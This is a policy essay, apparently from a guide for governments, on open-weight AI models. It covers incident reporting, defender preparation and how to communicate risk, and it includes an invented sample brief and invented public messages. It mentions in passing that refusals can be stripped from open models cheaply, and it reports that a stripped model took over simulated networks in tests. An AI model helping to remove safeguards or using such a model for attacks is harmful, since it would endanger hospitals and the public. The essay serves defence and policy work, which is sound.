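Suppose someone removes the refusals from an open model and uploads it under a false name, and a gang then uses it in an attack that closes a hospital. In Europe, the hospital would normally have to report the attack under NIS2 within 24 hours, but anyone involved may never report it as an AI incident.

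The original developer doesn't learn of an incident unless an investigator or journalist gets in touch. The EU code directs developers to look for incidents in police reports, news and research, and to make it easy for others to report them. These measures help only once somebody has identified the model involved.

A person who modifies an open model probably has no duty to report an incident, even if they act under their real name. EU guidelines generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than it takes to remove refusals, which can be done in minutes on a few machines. SB 53's rule on unauthorised changes to weights has a similar gap, because an open model's licence usually authorises people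 to change it.

Hosting platforms have few duties under these AI laws. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the police promptly, but a stripped model on a download page rarely gives a host reason to suspect a particular crime.

The simplest remedy is to use the reports that victims already file. A government could add four questions to the standard form for reporting cyberattacks: whether the victim suspects AI, which model, how sure they are, and whether investigators have a copy of the files. "Unknown" must be an acceptable answer, or people will guess to complete the form. The cybersecurity agency would pass the answers to the AI monitoring unit, which could look for the same variant in other reports.

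California must also provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Such a channel will attract mistaken and malicious reports, but people can use it without first finding whoever modified the model. Platforms could use it to report a dangerous variant before anyone has been hurt.

More reporting takes time from the people trying to contain an attack. A company that operates in Europe, China and several American states may have to file half a dozen reports in the first three days. Authorities would help more by sharing a single form than by adding another deadline.

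### Preparation that works against any model

Preparation gets too little money because, as Mengesha argues, the benefits spread across society while the costs fall on whoever prepares. This is a good argument for public funding. For example, a hospital that patches quickly also protects its neighbours, but it alone pays for the technicians.

Estimates differ on how soon defenders will need it. OpenAI expects open models to match the capabilities seen in July "soon". Robinson thinks most attackers are further from that level, because the prototype had no safeguards, could work for a very long time and probably had an enormous computing budget. AISI's tests since then are more consistent with OpenAI's expectation, but budgets will still limit how many people can attempt such attacks.

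**Early access for defenders.** In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software while the model was closed to the public. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If they used all of their $100 million in free use, the computing cost averaged about $10,000 per vulnerability, excluding the cost of checking and fixing it.

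Sorting through reports of flaws and writing fixes is now harder than finding the flaws, and Transformer argues that defenders lack the capacity to do it. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups alongside the $100 million in free use. A government that funds a similar programme should spend a much larger share on the people who maintain software, many of whom are volunteers.

An open-weight developer can offer the same head start, but only before it publishes the weights. Once the weights are out, organisations outside the programme face the model without having had time to prepare, so the choice of partners matters. If the developer includes only large American companies, for example, it will leave out the small firm that makes software for a country's ambulances.

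**Faster patching** is the most direct way for a government to gain time, since a month saved on installing fixes is worth as much as an extra month of lag. Robinson cites data from Black Kite, which rates companies' security. Companies with the most exposed systems and uncontrolled risks had a 41% chance of a ransomware attack, compared with 0.14% for the least exposed. Some of this almost 300-fold difference probably comes from the size and type of company, and Black Kite sells the ratings. Still, the data suggest that ordinary maintenance matters a great deal, whatever tools attackers use.

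**DNA-synthesis screening.** Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs biological material. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and compare the sequence with those of known threats, whichever model the customer used. However, AI can also design sequences that differ from those of known threats. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested screening software on computer-made variants of proteins of concern and found that it missed many. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the study does not show whether the variants would be dangerous.

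Screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a customer refused by one company can try another. In much of the world, screening is voluntary, which puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage at home, but governments would have to agree on a shared requirement to cover suppliers abroad.

SANS wants every AI agent in a company to have a named human owner, and someone with authority to shut it down without asking first. A ministry needs to be equally clear about its own powers. It should also rehearse an emergency plan that includes after-hours phone numbers for the main hosting platforms, draft warnings, response crews under contract, and a tested model that can analyse attack logs without sending them abroad.

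Practical drills should time each step, from the first call to the finished job. A ministry could ask a host to suspend a harmless test file, have a hospital restore one system from a clean copy, or make a public website read-only. At least one drill a year should start without notice on a Saturday, the day of the week when the Hugging Face break-in began.

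## Explaining the tradeoffs to decision makers and the public

A ministry should write separate texts for decision makers and the public, because one text can't serve both well. A minister who may ask a developer to delay a release has to compare options before a deadline. Most members of the public instead need to know what is happening, whether they should do anything, and what the government chose and why.

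Most of the evidence on how to write messages about open-weight models comes from other fields, such as climate science, medicine, weather forecasting and intelligence work. It is a reasonable guide, but these messages might work differently.

### A one-page brief on a new release

The developer, the model and the numbers in this sample are invented. The government in it can ask for a delay but cannot order one.

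**Decision:** Should the government ask Tarn Labs to postpone publishing the weights of its model Tarn 4?

**Deadline:** Thursday 18 March 2027, 5 pm. If we do nothing, Tarn Labs publishes on Monday 22 March.

**Advice:** Option 2, though the case for it is not strong. Start emergency patching now under every option.

| Option | Who gains | Who loses | Hospitals exposed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
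| 1. Let publication go ahead | Clinics and companies waiting for the model, and Tarn Labs | 140 hospitals with unpatched software | 60 days |
| 2. Ask for a 60-day delay, with early access for software makers | The 140 hospitals | Clinics and companies that have to wait, and Tarn Labs if a rival publishes first | 0 days, unless a rival publishes |
| 3. Ask Tarn Labs to sell access and never publish | The 140 hospitals, and sellers of closed models | Anyone who needs to run the model in-house, and outside researchers | 0 days, until a rival publishes |

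We know that Tarn 4, with its refusals removed, took over a simulated company network in 6 of 20 attempts. The best model already available for download did so in 2 of 20. The difference could be due to chance. Tarn 4 used two flaws in software that 140 of our hospitals run.

We assume that the software's maker needs 30 days to fix the flaws and that emergency crews need 30 more to install the fixes. We also assume it is likely (60–75%) that nobody else will publish an equal model within 60 days, based on the judgement of four analysts whose own estimates ran from 45% to 85%.

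**Cannot be undone:** Publication. We can end a delay on any day, but the clinics will not get the lost weeks back.

Forty more attempts with each model will finish on Wednesday. This advice would change to option 1 if Tarn 4 no longer does better after those attempts, or if a rival publishes an equal model first.

**Tarn Labs' reply:** "Sixty clinics have planned around 22 March, and attackers will soon get an equal model from abroad."

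The minister can see from the deadline line what happens if nobody decides. This matters more than usual here because doing nothing leads to the only outcome that can't be reversed. The table also shows who loses under the recommended option. If a brief lists no losers, its writer is probably promoting the option instead of giving advice.

The developer has a separate line in the brief because the institute that tests models may come to see every release as a threat. A minister can also use the brief directly, which suits the officials in the European exercises, who wanted specific advice.

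Reporting the results as "30% against 10%" would have made the difference sound conclusive, but each figure comes from only 20 attempts. Six successes are plausible for a model with a true success rate from about 15% to 52%, and two are plausible for a model with a rate from about 3% to 30%. Those ranges overlap a good deal, so it is worth waiting until Wednesday.

### Why words need numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

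Climate scientists tried to prevent this by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities its authors meant. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they could look the definitions up. Their answers fit the definitions better when the sentences included the numbers next to the words. Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014 and found the same pattern.

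If readers of AI briefs behave the same way, describing probabilities in words alone will make a remote disaster seem more likely than the writer means and a near-certain benefit seem less likely, even if an annex defines the terms.

Official definitions of "likely" also conflict, and a minister may read documents using three of them in one week. The IPCC uses the word to mean a probability above 66%, British intelligence analysts use it to mean 55–75%, and American ones use it to mean 55–80%.

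Anyone who reports a number should say what it counts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Many thought it meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. A minister who hears that a model has "a 30% success rate" could similarly conclude that it can break into 30% of the country's companies.

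Officials often resist numerical probabilities because a percentage makes a guess look more solid. Giving a range and its source addresses this reasonable concern. Readers are less likely to mistake "Likely (60–75%), in the judgement of four analysts" for a measurement than "62%", and the range still corrects anyone who thought "likely" meant 95%.

### What the public thinks about open models

There is no good recent poll of the general public on open-weight models. The most direct poll is from 2 to 6 September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates caution about AI. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it.

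The announcement does not quote the question. AIPI says it simplified the wording because most people would not know what model weights are. That was sensible, but it is unclear what the respondents pictured. The word "powerful" probably mattered a lot, since few people would have objected to a model on a farmer's phone that diagnoses cassava leaves. The term "open source" is also confusing. TIME, reporting on a later AIPI poll, describes it as releasing a model's source code, which matters less than the weights.

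*What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) describes another AIPI poll, from July 2024, in which nearly 1,000 people chose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the more secure models by 43 points. Few people would choose a product described as less secure, so this result is weak evidence of their views on open weights. When the same poll asked whether staying ahead of China or keeping Americans safe should come first, respondents chose safety by 15 points. By choosing which result to cite, an official could use this poll to argue either that voters care most about China or that they don't.

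AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) provides the clearest example of a wording effect. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and presented three policies, two at a time. "No regulation" left all responsibility for illegal acts with users. "Regulatory guardrails" required safety measures for the most advanced models. "Ban" made it illegal, for the time being, to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence".

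| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

"63% want a ban" and "only 21% want a ban" are both accurate reports of the same survey. At least 42% of the sample chose the ban in one question but not in the other. Their answers are consistent, because someone can like guardrails best and still prefer a ban to nothing.

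That survey did not ask about open models, but 86% of respondents agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Although the statement, taken literally, rules out publishing the weights of such systems, critics of open models should not cite the result as public opposition to publishing them. The survey did not tell respondents that an off switch would rule out downloads, or what people would lose without them.

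People also answer questions on subjects they know nothing about. Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Some of the answers about open-sourcing AI are probably uninformed in the same way.

Opinions on open models also depend on who is asked. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* describes the public comments on open models that the US government collected for its 2024 review. People who write to a government agency about model weights are not typical voters. Drummond describes a survey of businesses that Public First conducted for Meta. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports a survey of AI users in which 71% of Americans and 87% of EU respondents were willing to adopt Chinese models. More than half would do so only if the model ran outside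 China. Published weights make that possible, though respondents may not have been thinking about openness.

Polls on AI in general show wide support for oversight. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, and that people worry much more about others using AI to do harm than about AI itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

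Support for stricter AI rules is less certain when a poll question mentions a downside. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules in April even if America might lose its lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents to a Politico poll in September were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable. The questions differed, so the two polls can't show whether opinion changed. Nearly all this evidence is also American, and GovAI warns in *What does the public think about AI* that attitudes can vary between regions.

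A ministry that wants to know what its own public thinks could ask something like this:

> Some companies publish AI models that anyone can download, change and run, and that nobody can take back. Supporters say this lets people use AI cheaply and keep their data private. Critics say it lets criminals use AI and nobody can stop them. Should the law let companies publish their most capable models without conditions, require a government safety test first, or forbid publication?

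Half the sample should hear the critics first. A separate group should get the question without the safety-test option, because the AIPI results show how strongly a middle option attracts people. Each split makes the poll less precise. With two groups of 500, a gap of less than about 6 points could be due to chance. With two groups of 1,000, that threshold is still about 4 points.

### What people say after hearing the arguments

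In public deliberation, people receive information and hear opposing arguments before giving their views. The closest large example on AI policy is a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), in which 1,202 American adults went through a briefing with opposing expert views. University of Maryland (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

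This is better evidence than an ordinary poll because people knew what they might be giving up. But they did not discuss it with each other, and a briefing can steer people's answers. The briefing's section on AI already in use starts with a list of failures, such as wrong information and biased treatment. A supporter of open models would want it to also list things people had built.

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held discussions in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. However, the discussions were about how chatbots should behave, a subject in which Meta had a stake. A government could adapt the format for open weights by bringing together about 60 randomly chosen people for two weekends. They could question a developer, a hospital's IT manager and a police investigator, and then decide about two or three specific releases. Supporters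 and critics of open release should both approve the briefing before the participants see it.

### Common messages and what they leave out

Most people will have heard a slogan about a ministry's policy before the ministry explains it. Astral Codex Ten quotes one from supporters of open models, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and adds that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property. On the other side, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes a writer who called open-source AI "uniquely dangerous". American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* recommends that policymakers manage the risks instead of treating open models as the problem. The table paraphrases these and three other familiar messages.

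| Message | What it gets right | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If we ban open models, only criminals will have them | A ban binds law-abiding people first, and foreign weights stay online | Few criminals can train a leading model, so they depend on somebody publishing one |
| Only an open model is really yours | Nobody can switch off or alter your copy | You still need someone to make the next version, and the largest models need hardware few people own |
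| Manage the risks, don't blame open models | Most open models raise little concern | Which result would be bad enough to stop a release, and who decides |
| Restrict open models and China wins | Users may turn to Chinese models | People in China can download American ones too |
| Open models are uniquely dangerous | Nobody can monitor or recall the copies | Most downloads are of small models, and closed models have caused serious incidents |
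| You wouldn't publish plans for a bomb | Publication is permanent | A bomb has one use and a model has thousands, and an attacker needs more than advice |
| Wait until we know it's safe | A government can end a delay but not undo a release | Waiting has victims too, and no test can prove a model safe |

The first message is strongest when an equally capable foreign model is already available online. The weakest message against release is the comparison of open models to bombs. It implies that every model's worst use is its only use, and a policy based on it would have kept GLM-5.2 from the staff investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

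*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which AI experts were split on banning open models, even though the question specified models that "can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Some may have doubted that such a ban would work, which is different from thinking the models harmless. A slogan is too short to explain that difference.

A ministry can often correct a slogan by adding what it leaves out. For example, it could say, "A ban would stop our own developers but not foreign ones, so it would delay criminals only until someone else publishes a similar model." This is longer than either side's slogan, but both sides could accept it.

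### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Stating uncertainty about a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source in five experiments by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020). Officials often fear a stronger reaction, that people will stop listening if they admit to not knowing something. The experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people. They read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and noticed the uncertainty when it was stated. Most of the fall in trust came from verbal statements, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges did little harm.

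In a less encouraging later study, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) gave people health information and told some of them how good the evidence was. Those told that it was poor or uncertain trusted the information less and relied on it less in their decisions. Telling people that it was good made little difference. Some of that loss of trust is surely right, since people ought to rely less on poor evidence. But a ministry that is honest about a weak test result will also lose some trust in the information it gives.

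Governments can lose more trust by claiming false certainty than by admitting uncertainty. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that sounded either certain or uncertain, then told them the vaccine might work less well than hoped. Trust fell less among those who had read the uncertain version. Something similar could happen with open models, because what officials know about them changes within weeks. New test results may contradict a minister who has already declared a model safe.

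None of these experiments involved an attack in progress, when people are frightened and have to act. Guidance for that situation comes mostly from public health and disaster work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tell officials to be first, right and credible, and to express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first and being right often conflict. The World Health Organization's outbreak guidelines of 2005 favour announcing early, even with incomplete information, because rumours spread when officials say nothing. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), reviewing research on disaster warnings, advise officials to state the danger, the place, the time, what people should do and who is speaking.

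The hard part of warning the public about AI is saying what people should do. Officials can tell people to go uphill in a flood, but most households can do nothing in response to a warning that a capable open model exists except install software updates, which they should have been doing anyway.

### The December 2026 cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

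| What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
| --- | --- |
| The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
| The US standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected | How the models found them |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Exactly when they found them |
| Both companies will move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027 | How much time and computing an attack would take |

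The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

Withholding the names of the algorithms was defensible because the advice to move to the newer standards applies to everybody, whichever algorithms are involved. Naming one would have told attackers where to look, and a capable model makes such a hint more useful to them. Even the reassurances narrow the search a little, since each one rules something out.

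Leaving out the name of the affected encryption hurt people whose risk depends on it. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures that rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies did not say whether those signatures are affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) describes a sharp fall. Prices move for many reasons, but traders had little other information.

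The government's messages were harder to follow. On 2 December the three agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, because a spy service can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a method. That matters for secrets that must last 20 years, but hardly at all for a purchase made today. A single notice that distinguished long-term secrets from everyday data would have been clearer.

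"Immediate" also should have come with a timeframe, since it could mean this week or this decade. Readers had to infer the urgency from the companies' plans, which the companies had moved up from several years out to the first half of 2027.

Journalists emphasized different points from the same short text. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) led with the reassurance. *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) led with the discovery, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) led with the age of the flaws. Someone who reads only one headline could come away calm or alarmed, depending on which one. A government can't control which point journalists choose, but it can open with the sentence it most wants people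 to remember and write it so that it makes sense on its own.

The best feature of the episode was an outside check by Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use and posed no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). People could not inspect the methods, but they no longer had to rely only on the companies and their own government.

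Both sides of the debate on open weights can cite this case. The companies could restrict access to the findings and add safeguards to their models, neither of which would have been possible with an equally capable published model. But The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

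The warning is also useful only for a limited time. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months before open models matched closed ones at hacking. If the same lag applied to this skill, counting from 5 December, open models would have it between early April and early July 2027, a period that falls mostly before the companies' own deadline. Nobody has measured the lag for this kind of mathematics, and open models probably take longer to match models that their developers have not released. The estimate is a reason to start moving to the newer standards now, but it is a poor basis for predicting an attack.

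### Three public messages

These drafts continue the story of Tarn 4 and assume the government follows the advice in the brief. A real ministry should show each draft to a few dozen people before using it and ask them what they would do next.

**Before the release:**

> Tarn Labs will publish its AI model Tarn 4 on 21 May. Anyone will be able to download it, change it and run it. Clinics and small companies can then use it without sending their records elsewhere. Criminals can use it too, and nobody will be able to recall it. In our tests it broke into a practice network in 6 of 20 attempts. We do not know how well it would do against a real one. We asked for a 60-day delay so that hospitals could update their software, and 131 of the 140 have done so. You can help protect yourself by turning on automatic updates. Our test results are on our website, with the arguments for and against our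 decision. We will report again on 21 June.

It gives a benefit before the risk, and some critics will object to that order. The ministry could test both orders, but it shouldn't leave out the benefit or the risk, or hide the nine hospitals that are still exposed.

**After a credible warning:**

> Researchers have found a serious weakness in RemoteDesk, a program that lets staff work from home. AI models that anyone can download may be able to exploit it. We know of no attacks so far. The maker expects to have a fix on Thursday. If your organisation uses RemoteDesk, disconnect it from the internet until then. If you do not use it, you do not need to do anything. We are withholding the technical details because they would help attackers. Cybersecurity agencies in two other countries have checked the finding. We will give an update on Thursday at 6 pm, even if the fix is late.

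Unlike the cryptography statement, this message names the product, because people need to know which program to disconnect. Publishing the name also helps attackers, so it makes sense only if critical services already know it and enough other organisations will disconnect within hours.

**During an incident:**

> A cyberattack has closed the emergency departments at Northgate and St Anne's hospitals. In an emergency, call an ambulance as usual. Crews are taking patients to other hospitals. If you have an appointment at either hospital today, stay at home unless the hospital calls you. We are sorry for the worry this is causing. We do not yet know who is responsible or whether they used AI. Technicians are checking other hospitals tonight. We will give the next update at 4 pm.

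Reporters will ask about Tarn 4 within the hour. The ministry should confirm that it tested the model in March, point to the published results, and say that investigators have not yet identified the attackers' tools. Guessing whether the attackers used Tarn 4 could shape the law before anyone knows what happened.

### When informing becomes persuading

A government that explains open models to the public is seldom neutral about them. It may have funded a developer or want new powers over one, and it chooses which facts to publish. It could use the AIPI survey alone to tell voters either that most people want a ban or that hardly anyone does.

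This has happened with other policies. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal spending, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken a ban on covert propaganda while promoting a water rule. The agency had asked supporters to share a fairly ordinary message on social media, and this counted as covert propaganda because their followers could not tell that the agency had written it.

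*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advises communicators to inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence and prepare people for misinformation. An obvious objection is that people want instructions, not a balanced discussion of ransomware, from a hospital under attack, and that a government is right to press them to install a fix.

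The rule fits the policy debate better than the emergency. Installing a fix is the sensible choice for nearly everybody, but the decision to allow a release depends on people's values as well as on facts. Ministers may argue for their choice, since they answer to voters for it, but they should do so under their own names. The agency that tests models and issues warnings should stay out of the argument, or people who dislike the policy may ignore the warnings.

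The line between instructing the public and arguing for a policy is not always clear. "Update your software, because dangerous open models are spreading" does both. An agency can drop the second half without losing anything people need in order to act. It can also publish every version of a message it tested, which makes it awkward to choose the one that most increased support for a policy.

Tests of a message should measure how well readers understand the tradeoffs. After reading it, people should be able to give the best argument against their own position, whether they favour or oppose the release. If a draft wins support for the policy but leaves readers no better able to do this, the agency should rewrite it.
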